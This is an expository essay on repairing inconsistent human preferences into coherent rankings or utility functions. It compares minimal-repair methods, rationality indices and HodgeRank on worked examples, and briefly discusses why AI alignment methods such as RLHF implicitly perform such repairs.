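# Non-uniqueness of coherent utilities reconstructed from inconsistent human preferences

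## Cycles, reversals and why no utility function fits them

Economists and decision theorists usually describe what a person wants with a utility function, which gives each option a number, with higher numbers for the options the person likes more. This works only if the person's choices are consistent, and often they aren't. Someone may choose A over B, B over C, and then C over A, or take the safe option under one wording of a choice and the risky option under another wording of the same choice. No utility function fits choices like these. Many procedures can still produce a coherent ranking or utility function from them, but different procedures often produce different results from the same choices.

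### Preferences and the numbers that stand for them

A preference relation records how a person ranks options, pair by pair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that, for a finite list of options, a utility function can represent the relation if and only if the relation is complete and transitive. Completeness means that the person can compare every pair, with ties allowed. Transitivity means that a person who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. When both conditions hold, the options can be ordered from best to worst, and any assignment of numbers that preserves this order, including ties, is a utility function for the relation.

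At this stage the numbers represent only the order of the options, which isn't enough to evaluate gambles. A coin flip between options with utilities 2 and 4 averages 3, which beats the 2.5 from a coin flip between options with utilities 0 and 5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the four options in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, so it now beats the first.

Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, got meaningful distances between utilities by asking people about gambles. If a person prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam, we can offer them a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam and adjust the odds until they like it exactly as much as a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. A gamble's expected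 utility is then the sum of each prize's utility times its probability, and the person prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that this works for exactly those people whose preferences over gambles obey four axioms. The first two are completeness and transitivity. The third, continuity, requires that if B lies between A and C in the person's ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. This means no outcome is so terrible that even the tiniest chance of it rules a gamble out. The fourth, independence, requires that a person's preference between two gambles stay the same when both are mixed with the same third prospect at the same probability.

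### What goes wrong with a cycle

A cycle is a set of preferences that returns to its start, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. No utility function fits a cycle, because A's utility would have to be greater than B's, B's greater than C's, and C's greater than A's, which would make A's utility greater than itself.

If a utility function u represented a preference for A over B, B over C and C over A, then u(A) > u(B), u(B) > u(C) and u(C) > u(A). Together, these inequalities imply u(A) > u(A), which is impossible.

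A person can have cyclic preferences without being careless. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and in those cases takes the cup with less sugar. The drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers the sweeter cup. So the drinker prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

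Philosophers disagree about whether this person is making a mistake. Larry Temkin has argued that transitivity can fail when a different feature matters most in each comparison, as when a buyer compares one pair of cars on speed, another on safety and the last on looks. John Broome answers that how good a fully described option is doesn't depend on what it is compared with. Gustafsson sides with transitivity, arguing that a cycle lets other people take the person's money. Somebody who holds A will pay a little to swap it for C, a little more to swap C for B, and a little more to swap B for A, and will end up with A again and less money. A person who foresees the whole series of offers could refuse some of them, so Gustafsson constructs other versions of the scheme that are meant to exploit that person too.

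If the argument succeeds, it gives a reason to remove the cycle but doesn't show which ranking should replace it. Any order of the three options, such as A, B, C or C, A, B, stops the losing trades.

### Reversals

A reversal is a set of choices whose direction flips with wording, timing or another feature that should not matter under a single utility function. People often violate frame invariance, the principle given in Encyclopedia.com's *Decision Theory* that a person's evaluation of an act should not depend on how someone describes its consequences.

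The essay *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* uses hyperbolic discounting, a simple mathematical model of timing reversals, as an example. In this model, a reward's value falls steeply over the first days of waiting and more gently after that. Suppose a reward t days away is worth its amount divided by 1 + 0.2t. Then $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth about 92, so the person takes the $100. If both rewards are moved back by thirty days, the values become about 14.3 and 15.3, and the person would rather wait for the $110. Thirty days later, the same person switches to the $100. This reversal never happens with exponential discounting, where value drops by the same proportion every day.

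A reversal between just two options is enough to rule out a utility function, because the function would have to satisfy both u(A) > u(B) and u(B) > u(A). A reversal can also underlie a cycle, where it is harder to see.

### Three flats

In an invented example, a person choosing between flats A, B and C faces each pair ten times, five when calm and five in a hurry. Calm and hurried are two contexts, or circumstances in which a person makes a choice.

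| Pair | Calm | Hurried | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 5–0 | B wins 3–2 | A wins 7–3 |
| B against C | C wins 4–1 | B wins 5–0 | B wins 6–4 |
| C against A | C wins 4–1 | C wins 5–0 | C wins 9–1 |
| Ranking by majority | C, A, B | B, C, A | none: A over B, B over C, C over A |

In each context, the majority of choices gives a perfectly good ranking. Pool the two, and the result is a cycle.

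Voting theorists call this pattern Condorcet's paradox, in which voters with coherent rankings produce cyclic majority preferences. The textbook version needs three voters, but two contexts are enough here because the margins differ. Both contexts put C over A. They disagree about A and B, where the calm 5–0 for A outweighs the hurried 3–2 for B, and about B and C, where the hurried 5–0 for B outweighs the calm 4–1 for C. The combined preferences therefore put A over B, B over C and C over A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences describes a general result of this kind by Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause, who showed that no rule for combining a person's rankings on separate aspects can meet four plausible-looking conditions and also produce a complete and transitive overall ranking.

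The cycle could be noise, since there are only ten choices per pair. A person with no preference between B and C would pick B six or more times out of ten about 38% of the time, so the pooled 6–4 result is weak evidence of a preference for B. The split between conditions is harder to attribute to chance, because B won only one of the five calm choices but all five hurried ones. Reading the calm 4–1 result as a preference for C treats the single choice of B as a slip, which is reasonable but is already a small correction to the data.

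A repair is any procedure that takes inconsistent choices and returns a coherent ranking or utility function. Discarding the hurried choices gives the ranking C, A, B, while discarding the calm ones gives B, C, A. Many other repairs use all thirty comparisons in the record.

### The Allais pair

Gambles give rise to a different sort of conflict, one with no cycle in it. The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known case in 1953, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* presents it with these prizes. People choose once between two long shots:

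- a 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing
- an 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing

They also choose between a certainty and a gamble:

- $1 million for certain
- an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing

Most people go for the $5 million among the long shots and for the certain million in the other choice. Set u($0) = 0 and u($5m) = 1, which costs nothing in generality, and write x for u($1m). The two choices then require:

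> Long shots: 0.10 > 0.11x, so x < 10/11.
>
> Certainty: x > 0.89x + 0.10, so x > 10/11.

No value of x satisfies both preferences, because together they violate the independence axiom. In each choice, one option has an 11% chance of $1 million where the other has a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The two choices differ only in the remaining 89%, which yields nothing in the choice between long shots and $1 million in the other. Since that 89% is the same for both options within each choice, under independence it should not affect which option is preferred.

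Changing either choice makes the pair coherent. If the long-shot choice changes, so that the person takes the 11% chance of $1 million, then x lies above 10/11. If the certainty choice changes instead, x lies below 10/11. The arithmetic gives no reason to prefer one repair over the other.

Values of x, the utility of $1 million on a scale where $0 is 0 and $5 million is 1, describe different attitudes to risk. Expected utility theory explains caution about money by letting each extra dollar add less utility than the one before. If x is above 10/11, the first million is worth more than ten times as much as the next four million together, and the person would refuse to trade a certain million for a 90% chance of five. If x is below 10/11, the person might still be very cautious, with x at 0.9, or might be neutral about risk, with every dollar counting equally and x at 0.2. Either way, they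 would trade the certain million for a 91% chance of five. More questions about gambles could narrow x down. The answers could also suggest which of the two Allais choices to revise, but only to someone who already thinks that a choice that disagrees with the rest should be revised.

Some philosophers prefer to keep both choices and redescribe the outcomes. On this view, getting nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than plain nothing, because it brings regret. This removes the conflict. For example, if "nothing, with regret" has a utility of −1, the certainty choice requires only x > 9/11, so any x between 9/11 and 10/11 fits both choices.

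This seems right for people who really would feel the regret. As a general policy, though, it would remove every inconsistency. "Flat B, chosen in a hurry" and "flat B, chosen calmly" could also count as different options, and so could any other pair that prevented a utility function from fitting. People's choices would then give no evidence of how much they like flat B. So whether a set of choices needs repair depends partly on a prior decision about which differences between options are real.

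### Three kinds of non-uniqueness

Even consistent preferences don't fix a single utility function. In the holiday example, Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff could have utilities 0, 3/4 and 1, or equally well 1, 4 and 5. Multiplying every utility by a positive number and adding a constant changes the zero and the unit, as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit does. This is harmless because every choice between gambles stays the same.

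Ties within one repair method are not harmless. Take a method that looks only at who won each pair in the pooled flat data, ignores the margins, and overturns as few of those results as it can. Overturning one result is enough to break the cycle, and any of the three will do:

- Overturn A over B, and the ranking is B, C, A, the same as the hurried one.
- Overturn B over C, and it is C, A, B, the same as the calm one.
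- Overturn C over A, and it is A, B, C, which puts A on top although A lost to C nine times out of ten.

These three are equally good by the method's own standard, so *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* defines a repair so that it may return a set of consistent orders. Anyone who needs a single ranking must choose from the set by some further criterion.

Sensible methods can also each give a definite answer and still disagree completely. Tran (2011), in *Pairwise ranking*, studied three established methods for turning a table of pairwise comparisons into scores. Tran proved that for any two of these methods, and any two rankings of the same four or more options, there is a table of comparisons from which one method produces the first ranking and the other produces the second, even if the rankings are exact opposites. The theorem doesn't show how often such disagreements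 occur, and it doesn't cover cases with only three options.

### Why an AI system would need a repair

Much work on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people want, assumes that a person has a utility function for the system to learn. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) find this assumption in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from behaviour, and in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which infers them from people's judgements of a system's outputs. These methods allow for mistakes. The usual model makes the probability of choosing an option c proportional to exp(β·U(c)), where U(c) is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. But in this model, the higher-utility option in any pair is chosen more than half the time in the long run. If the pooled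 figures for the flats were long-run rates, no values of U could reproduce them. A fitting program would still return a utility for each of the three flats, and those numbers would rank the flats, possibly with ties.

So the repair happens even if nobody intended it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) argues that the pooled judgements of consistent people can form a cycle, and that any single fixed target, such as a reward score, has to break the cycle somewhere to produce a ranking. In the flats example, one person in two moods is enough to cause the same problem. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises the related worry that a system aligned to a snapshot of somebody's preferences may misrepresent their longer-term commitments.

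Repairing inconsistent preferences sometimes seems plainly helpful. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* describes a hypothetical assistant to a gambling addict whose cyclic preferences lose money at the casino, though the addict otherwise cares about money. Repair is less clearly helpful in the example of the flats. In the pooled record, the person usually chose C over A, B over C and A over B, so whichever flat an assistant rents, there is another that the person usually chose over it.

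## Repairs that change as little as possible

When a person's choices conflict, no coherent ranking can agree with all of them. A natural policy is to choose a ranking that contradicts as little of the data as possible, by some stated count or weight. Such a ranking is a minimal repair. Researchers have proposed many measures, from the number of arrows in a diagram of the choices to the money a swindler could extract from the person, and these don't all lead to the same ranking.

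### Preferences as arrows

A directed graph can represent a set of preferences, with a point for each option and, for each pair, an arrow from the preferred option to the other. If exactly one arrow joins every two options, mathematicians call the graph a tournament, because it resembles the results of a competition in which everyone plays everyone else and no match ends in a draw. The pooled record of the three flats, without the margins, is a tournament with arrows from A to B, B to C and C to A.

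A feedback arc set is a set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycle, and a minimum feedback arc set is one with the fewest arrows. In a tournament, reversing the arrows in a minimum feedback arc set instead of deleting them produces a ranking. *Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP* (Lampis, 2021) describes the Slater rule, a voting rule based on this idea that picks a winner by disregarding as few head-to-head results as possible. A ranking that reverses the fewest arrows is called a Slater order.

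Real records of preferences often have gaps, so *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* starts from arbitrary directed graphs and measures changes by edit distance. Adding or removing an arrow counts as one edit, so reversing an arrow counts as two. The essay proves that the rankings at the smallest edit distance are exactly those obtained by removing a minimum feedback arc set and then filling in the missing comparisons in any way that creates no cycle.

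One might think that the two kinds of edit should have different prices. niplav, in *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, an earlier draft of the same work, asks whether adding a preference is a larger change than removing one, and a reader suggested treating a removal as 1.5 times as bad as an addition. As it happens, this makes no difference. A strict ranking of n options always has n(n − 1)/2 arrows, so a repair that removes r arrows from a graph with m arrows has to add n(n − 1)/2 − m + r. If each removal costs a and each addition costs b, then:

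> total cost = a·r + b·(n(n − 1)/2 − m + r) = (a + b)·r + a constant

The repair with the lowest total penalty is the one that removes the fewest arrows, whatever the two penalties are. The penalties affect the choice of repair only if they vary from pair to pair or if the final ranking may contain ties.

Edit distance doesn't break the tie between the three one-arrow repairs of the flats' cycle. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026), in *Tournaments determined by three and five voters*, note that any order of three options agrees with one or two arrows of a three-cycle, so no ranking can reverse fewer arrows than these repairs do. No other way of counting arrows could separate them, because every flat has the same position in the cycle, beating one other flat and losing to one. A method that uses only the arrows, and treats the flats' names as arbitrary labels, has to return all three rankings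 or declare a tie.

Minimal repairs overturn only preferences that belong to a three-cycle. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan prove that every minimum feedback arc set of a tournament is also a minimal set of arrows touching every three-cycle. Each overturned arrow therefore belongs to some three-cycle in which no other arrow is overturned.

### How many ties, and how hard they are to find

With more options, the number of equally small repairs can become very large. If a person's preferences over thirty options form ten separate three-cycles, with everything in a higher cycle preferred to everything in a lower one, each cycle can be repaired by reversing any one of its three arrows. That gives 3¹⁰, or 59,049, Slater orders, each of which reverses only ten of the 435 arrows. All these rankings have the same three options at the top, but they differ on which of the three is best.

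The number of Slater orders also has an upper bound. In a Slater order, each option must have an arrow to the one just below it, because otherwise swapping the two would save a reversal without affecting any other pair. Every Slater order therefore traces a Hamiltonian path, which is a route along the arrows that visits each option once. *Slater orders and Hamiltonian paths of tournaments* (2000) uses the largest possible number of such paths as an upper bound on the number of Slater orders. Alon (1989) proved in *The Maximum Number of Hamiltonian Paths in Tournaments* that this number is at most c·n^(3/2)·n!/2^(n−1) for some constant c. Since n options have n! rankings, the share that can be Slater orders is at most c·n^(3/2)/2^(n−1), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. With many options, requiring a minimal repair rules out nearly every ranking, but the number left may still be too large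 for anyone to read through.

Finding even one Slater order can be hard. The feedback arc set problem on tournaments is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows a method that solves all such problems quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Deciding whether a particular option tops some Slater order appears to be harder still, because it requires knowing the exact minimum. Lampis showed that this problem is complete for the class of problems a computer could solve quickly if it could get immediate answers to a batch of NP questions submitted all at once. This holds even for tournaments that come from the majority votes of only seven rankings.

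Hardness in this sense concerns the worst cases, and with three flats one can simply check all six rankings by hand. A computer can easily check the roughly 3.6 million rankings of ten options, but not the roughly 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rankings of twenty if it has to try them one by one. For large problems people often use approximate methods. Engle-Warnick and Mishagina (2016), in *Insensitivity to Prices in a Dictator Game*, used one that occasionally discards one more choice than it needs to. Because the largest consistent set of choices is sometimes not unique, they ran the method repeatedly, and the results barely changed, which suggests that non-uniqueness mattered little in their data. In a record with many ties, though, a program that stops at the first good ranking it finds breaks the tie by its search order, which has nothing to do with the person's preferences.

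### Counting every small graph

*Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* examines how common ties are by enumerating every directed graph with up to five options and finding all the minimal repairs of each. It then samples some larger graphs at random.

| Options | Graphs examined | Average number of minimal repairs | Share with a unique repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | all 512 | 2.6 | 28% |
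| 4 | all 65,536 | 4.9 | 16% |
| 5 | all 33,554,432 | 9.4 | 10% |
| 6 | 90,927 sampled | 18.1 | 6% |
| 7 | 1,580 sampled | 36.4 | 4% |

The average roughly doubles with each extra option. The essay conjectures that it grows without limit, but doesn't prove it.

Most of the graphs in this table are ambiguous because they are incomplete, so the table does not show that inconsistent people almost never have a unique repair. The enumeration includes graphs with missing arrows, with arrows in both directions between two options, and with arrows from an option to itself. For three options, the graph with no arrows counts as having six minimal repairs, although a person who has expressed no preferences has not contradicted themselves.

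With three options, there are 512 possible graphs. Arrows from an option to itself never affect whether the minimal repair is unique, and ignoring them leaves 64 graphs. Of these, 18 have a unique minimal repair and 46 have several. Only two of the 46 are complete three-cycles, one in each direction. The other 44 each have at least one pair of options with no arrow between them or with arrows both ways.

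The results differ a lot if we keep only tournaments, where the person has a strict preference between every two options. Of the eight tournaments on three options, six are already rankings and two are cycles, so 75% have a unique minimal repair and the average number of minimal repairs is 1.5. The figures are the same for the 64 tournaments on four options, compared with 16% and 4.9 in the full enumeration.

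So the table is mainly evidence of how little an incomplete record determines. This matters because real records are incomplete. A hundred options make 4,950 pairs, and nobody will compare them all. But the enumeration gives every graph equal weight, and there is no reason to think that people's preferences look like randomly drawn arrows.

### Overturning what was already consistent

Suppose a person prefers W to X, X to Y, Y to W, X to Z, and Z to W, and has never compared Y with Z. These preferences form two cycles, one through Y and one through Z, which share only the preference for W over X. Reversing that preference breaks both cycles, while keeping it would require reversing at least one other preference in each. Since Y and Z can go in either order, there are two minimal repairs, the rankings X, Y, Z, W and X, Z, Y, W. Both put W below X.

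*Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* uses a graph of this shape to show that minimal repairs can overturn a part of the graph that was already consistent. The essay defines a consistent part as a group of options that the person has compared completely and without a cycle, and that no other option can join without breaking one of these conditions. W and X form such a group. The essay's motivating case is someone with consistent preferences among fruits and among dairy products, but inconsistent preferences about food in general. It seems reasonable to want a repair that keeps the fruit and dairy rankings.

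I doubt many people would object to losing the single direct preference between W and X, since two chains of preferences support the opposite order.

The objection is stronger when the overturned part is large, and the essay extends its example to consistent parts of any size. In its enumeration, a consistent part survived on average in 99.5% of a graph's minimal repairs with three options and 96.9% with five. In the sample of graphs with seven options, the average was about 93%. The decline is slow, but 31% of the seven-option graphs lost some consistent part in at least one minimal repair.

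The essay also proves that if the options split into two groups, and the person prefers everything in the first group to everything in the second, then every minimal repair keeps that order between the groups. This holds even when the person's preferences within a group are inconsistent.

No method that returns a single ranking can always preserve every consistent part. In a three-cycle, each of the three arrows is a consistent part, and no ranking contains all three. The essay therefore weakens the requirement by letting a method return several rankings, provided that each consistent part appears in at least one of them. Its impossibility result shows that any such method must sometimes return a number of rankings that grows exponentially with the number of options.

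The proof uses the stack of three-cycles. With k cycles in the stack, a consistent part contains exactly one arrow from each cycle, so there are 3^k consistent parts. A ranking can agree with at most two arrows in each cycle, so it contains at most 2^k of these parts. Covering them all takes at least (3/2)^k rankings, which for the thirty options above means at least 58. Writing out the rankings therefore takes exponential time, so no fast algorithm can do it. According to the essay, a compact description of all these rankings might exist in some cases. But any method that breaks the cycles to produce a single ranking loses at least one consistent part, so the loss isn't specific to minimal repair.

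### Counting choices instead of arrows

The arrows alone don't show that flat C beat flat A nine times out of ten, while B beat C only six times out of ten. An obvious improvement is to penalize overturning a lopsided result more than overturning a close one.

John Kemeny proposed a rule of this kind for voting in 1959. Given several rankings, a Kemeny order has the fewest total disagreements with them, where a disagreement is a pair of options that the order and one of the rankings put in opposite orders. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan explain that if each majority arrow is weighted by its margin, the votes for it minus the votes against, then a Kemeny order reverses a set of arrows with the smallest total weight needed to remove every cycle. The Slater rule is the special case in which every arrow has the same weight.

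The same sum works when the data are one person's repeated choices. For the flats, the pooled results were 7–3 for A over B, 6–4 for B over C and 9–1 for C over A. The ranking C, A, B contradicts the three choices of B over A, the six choices of B over C and the single choice of A over C, which makes ten. The totals for all six rankings are:

| Ranking | Choices contradicted, out of 30 |
|---|---|
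| C, A, B | 10 |
| B, C, A | 12 |
| C, B, A | 14 |
| A, B, C | 16 |
| A, C, B | 18 |
| B, A, C | 20 |

Every ranking contradicts at least eight choices, because the person answered each question both ways and the minority answers add up to 3 + 4 + 1. For each arrow a ranking reverses, it contradicts additional choices equal to that arrow's margin. The ranking C, A, B is the minimal repair because it reverses only B over C, which has a margin of 2. Counting choices instead of arrows breaks the three-way tie for first place and moves A, B, C from that tie to fourth.

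C, A, B wins narrowly. If one of the seven choices of A over B had gone the other way, it would have tied with B, C, A at eleven contradicted choices, and a second such change would have put B, C, A ahead. The result also depends on how many times the person faced each pair. Suppose the person had faced B against C thirty times instead of ten and had split in the same proportion, 18–12. Then C, A, B would contradict 22 choices and B, C, A only 20, so the minimal repair would be different even though the person's tendencies were the same.

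The result also depends on whether the method starts from choices or from rankings. The calm choices gave the ranking C, A, B and the hurried ones gave B, C, A. If Kemeny's rule counts each of these as one vote, three rankings tie with two disagreements each: C, A, B; B, C, A; and C, B, A, which matches neither mood. Turning each mood's choices into a ranking before combining them discards the margins that broke the tie.

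Adding weights doesn't make the computation easier. Researchers had known since 2001 that finding a Kemeny order is NP-hard for four rankings, or any larger even number, but the case of three stayed open until July 2026. Peters (2026) proved in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* that this case is NP-hard too, using a central construction that came from an AI model, GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. Finding a Kemeny order can therefore be hard even for one person whose preferences are consistent within each of three moods, if there are enough options.

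### What counts as one error

Economists arrived at minimal repairs while trying to measure how far a shopper's behaviour departs from maximising a single preference. Many of their measures work by finding the ranking that best fits the behaviour. In *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, Apesteguia and Ballester write the main measures in a common notation, so they are easy to compare.

An observation (M, a) records that the person faced a menu M and chose a. The share of all observations that are (M, a) is f(M, a), and x P a means that the ranking P puts x above a. For purchases, w(x, M) is the smallest share of the budget whose removal would make x unaffordable. If a shopper has £1,000, w is 0.1 for an item that costs £900 and 0.3 for one that costs £700.

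> Houtman–Maks: the minimum over P of Σ f(M, a) × (1 if some x in M has x P a, otherwise 0)
>
> Swaps: the minimum over P of Σ f(M, a) × (the number of x in M with x P a)
>
> Varian: the minimum over P of Σ f(M, a) × (the largest w(x, M) with x in M and x P a, or 0 if there is none)
>
> Afriat: the minimum over P of the largest w(x, M) for any observed (M, a) and any x in M with x P a
>
> Money pump, for pairs of choices: Σ f(M, a) × f(N, b) × (m(b, M) + m(a, N))

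The Houtman–Maks index is the smallest share of choices one has to remove for the rest to fit a ranking. It counts each choice that wasn't the best available as one error, however bad the choice was. The swaps index, which Apesteguia and Ballester introduced, counts each better option that was passed over. If someone picks the worst of ten options, the Houtman–Maks index counts one error and the swaps index counts nine.

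Varian's and Afriat's indices measure errors in money. Passing over a better option is a small mistake if that option would have taken nearly the whole budget, since a little wasted money would explain the choice, and a large mistake if the option was cheap. This version of Varian's index adds up the mistakes. Afriat's index is the size of the largest one, so a shopper who makes a mistake once gets the same score as one who makes an equally large mistake every week.

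The money-pump index comes from Echenique, Lee and Shum, who add up the money a trader could extract from all the cycles in a person's choices. The formula above is Apesteguia and Ballester's simplified version. It covers pairs of observations in which the person chose a from one menu and b from another although both menus contained both options, and m(b, M) is the amount of money one would have to remove to make b unaffordable in M. The formula scores the inconsistency but doesn't include a ranking P, so it provides no repair. It also gives a bare three-cycle a score of zero, because no two of its menus have two options in common. The original version avoids this problem by including longer cycles.

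| Index | One unit of error | How errors combine | Gives a ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houtman–Maks | a choice that wasn't the best available | added up | yes |
| Swaps | a better option passed over | added up | yes |
| Varian | the budget share that would excuse a choice | added up | yes |
| Afriat | the budget share that would excuse a choice | only the largest counts | yes |
| Money pump | money a trader could extract | added up over cycles | no |

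For the flats, the first two indices both equal 10/30 and give the ranking C, A, B. They agree because every menu has just two options, so a person can pass over at most one better option in each choice.

Houtman–Maks and the swaps index can favor different rankings when menus have more than two options. Suppose a person chooses between Y and Z ten times and takes Z six times. They also choose from X, Y and Z seventeen times, taking X ten times, Y five times and Z twice. Under Houtman–Maks, the best ranking is X, Z, Y, with 11 errors against 13 for X, Y, Z. Under the swaps index, the best is X, Y, Z, with 15 swaps against 16 for X, Z, Y. With X ranked first, Houtman–Maks records one error whenever the person takes Y or Z from the larger menu, so its ranking of Y and Z depends only on the two-option choices. The swaps index also takes into account that the person chose Y more often than Z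 when they didn't choose X. Apesteguia and Ballester use an example of this kind to argue that Houtman–Maks neglects the severity of mistakes.

That seems a fair criticism, but the swaps count depends on how the options are divided up. If a menu lists three nearly identical versions of a better flat, missing them counts as three errors, but it would count as one if they were listed as a single option. Counting also fails when there are infinitely many options. Lu and Netzer (2023), in *The Swaps Index for Consumer Choice*, follow a proposal by Apesteguia and Ballester and replace the number of better options with the volume they occupy in the space of possible purchases. That volume depends in turn on the scale used to measure the goods.

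### Unique answers that disagree

Ties were the main problem with counting arrows, and the swaps index almost never produces them. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the best-fitting ranking, which they call the swaps preference, is unique for almost all data. Two rankings tie only if their error totals are exactly equal, which is a single linear equation in the frequencies f. The frequencies that satisfy it form a slice with no volume in the space of all possible data, just as a line has no area inside a square. There are finitely many pairs of rankings, so all the slices together still have no volume.

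The "almost all" claim depends on frequencies being able to take any value. Actual records contain whole numbers of choices, so ties can easily occur, as when one changed answer left two rankings of the flats tied at eleven. Apesteguia and Ballester point out that if a person chooses only once from each menu, ties no longer have measure zero, although they become rarer as the number of options grows. The bare three-cycle, with one choice per pair, is an example of such a tie.

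The uniqueness argument for the swaps index also works for the Houtman–Maks index and Varian's index, because both add up errors in proportion to their frequency. Each of the three indices therefore singles out one ranking for almost all data, but the argument does not imply that they single out the same one.

Adding rents to the example of the flats changes which ranking is the minimal repair. If the person has £1,000 a month, and A and B cost £900 each and C costs £700, then w is 0.1 for A and B and 0.3 for C. Under Varian's index, the ranking C, A, B treats ten choices as mistakes. The seven in which the person passed over C add 0.3 each, and the three choices of B over A add 0.1 each, for a total of 2.4 before dividing by thirty. The ranking B, C, A has a total of 1.4, the lowest of the six, so it becomes the minimal repair.

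Afriat's index gives a third answer. Any ranking that puts C above another flat makes at least one choice a mistake of size 0.3, while the two rankings with C at the bottom contain no mistake larger than 0.1. So A, B, C and B, A, C tie for first place. The person chose C over A nine times out of ten, but the one exception is enough to put C last, because only the largest mistake counts. Small shifts in the frequencies don't break this tie either, because the index doesn't use them.

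| Index | Minimal repair of the flats, with rents |
|---|---|
| Houtman–Maks and swaps | C, A, B |
| Varian | B, C, A |
| Afriat | A, B, C and B, A, C |

The person made the same thirty choices throughout, yet each flat ranks first under at least one index. Apesteguia and Ballester object that prices needn't match what is good for the person, which is a reason to distrust the two indices that use prices here. But that reason has to come from outside the data, and it doesn't settle the disagreement between Houtman–Maks and swaps, neither of which uses prices.

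Most evidence on how much the indices differ in practice compares their scores. Apesteguia and Ballester reanalysed an experiment in which 128 people aged 7, 11 or 21 chose bundles of two goods from eleven menus. Seventy were perfectly consistent. Among the other 58, the swaps index ranked people by consistency in almost the same order as the Houtman–Maks index, with a rank correlation of 0.97, where 1 would mean identical orderings. Its correlation was 0.83 with a simple count of contradictory pairs and 0.51 with Afriat's index. One participant had a fairly low Afriat score of 0.125 but needed six swaps over eleven choices, among the highest totals in the group.

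Ribeiro's *Comparative Rationality* tests the scores against a cautious standard, which ranks Alice as at least as rational as Bob only if Alice's choices are consistent on every collection of menus where Bob's are. In data from another experiment, existing indices disagreed with at least 20% of the comparisons that this standard could make. Engle-Warnick and Mishagina found that people with identical scores could behave substantially differently.

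None of this directly measures how often two indices would lead to different recommendations for the same person. A correlation of 0.97 means that two indices identify largely the same people as inconsistent, but they could still yield different preferences for an inconsistent person. In the invented choices among X, Y and Z, for example, the same two rankings come out best and second-best under both indices, with close scores but in opposite orders.

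The indices that add up errors belong to a large family. Apesteguia and Ballester define a general version in which the analyst may attach any positive weight to each kind of mistake, so that passing over A for B can count as worse than passing over B for C. In the record of the flats, the person gave each of the six possible answers at least once. Any of the six rankings can therefore be the minimal repair if the analyst gives tiny weights to the mistakes it implies and large weights to all the others. Apesteguia and Ballester defend equal weights with a set of axioms and a theorem about recovering a person's true preference. Without an argument for particular weights, "change as little as possible" permits any ranking of the three flats.

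## Repairs that fit a numerical score to all the choices

A repair can score every option instead of deciding which choices to overturn. It picks the scores whose differences best match the strengths of the person's preferences. This is quick to compute and gives a single set of scores. But it can rank one option above another that the person preferred when comparing the two directly, even when the preferences contain no cycle.

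### Strengths, scores and a remainder

Jiang, Lim and colleagues developed the method now called HodgeRank for large sets of ratings, such as viewers' ratings of films, in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008). *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* applies HodgeRank to a single agent's preferences.

The method starts with a strength of preference for each pair, which for the flats can be the margin divided by the number of choices. A beat B 7–3, so the strength of A over B is 0.4, and that of B over A is −0.4. The strength of B over C is 0.2, and that of C over A is 0.8. Jiang and colleagues call such a set of numbers a flow because it resembles currents running along the lines of a graph.

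The next step is to find the scores s that minimise the total squared error:

> Σ w_ij (s_i − s_j − y_ij)²

Here y_ij is the strength of i over j, w_ij is the number of times the person compared them, and the sum runs over all compared pairs. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so the scores are usually set to add up to zero. They are then unique if every two options are connected by a chain of comparisons.

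When the person has compared every pair equally often, an option's score is the sum of its strengths against the others, divided by the number of options:

> A: (0.4 − 0.8)/3 = −0.13
>
> B: (0.2 − 0.4)/3 = −0.07
>
> C: (0.8 − 0.2)/3 = 0.20

So the order is C, B, A. Subtracting the score differences from the observed strengths leaves a remainder:

| Pair | Observed strength | Difference in scores | Remainder |
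|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.40 | −0.07 | 0.47 |
| B over C | 0.20 | −0.27 | 0.47 |
| C over A | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

The remainder is the same for each pair because it is a pure cycle. Differences between scores must add up to zero around the loop, but the three strengths add up to 1.4, so least squares takes a third of the 1.4 from each pair. Each flat gains as much from this cycle as it loses, so the cycle does not affect the scores.

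Jiang and colleagues prove that any flow splits in exactly one way into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic part. The two parts are at right angles, so their squared sizes add up to the squared size of the whole flow. For the flats, the total squared size of 0.84 splits into 0.19 for the scores and 0.65 for the cycle, which means the scores explain only 22% of the total. With more options, the cyclic part can be split again, into cycles around triangles and cycles around longer loops that are consistent on every triangle. The second kind can occur only when some comparisons are missing.

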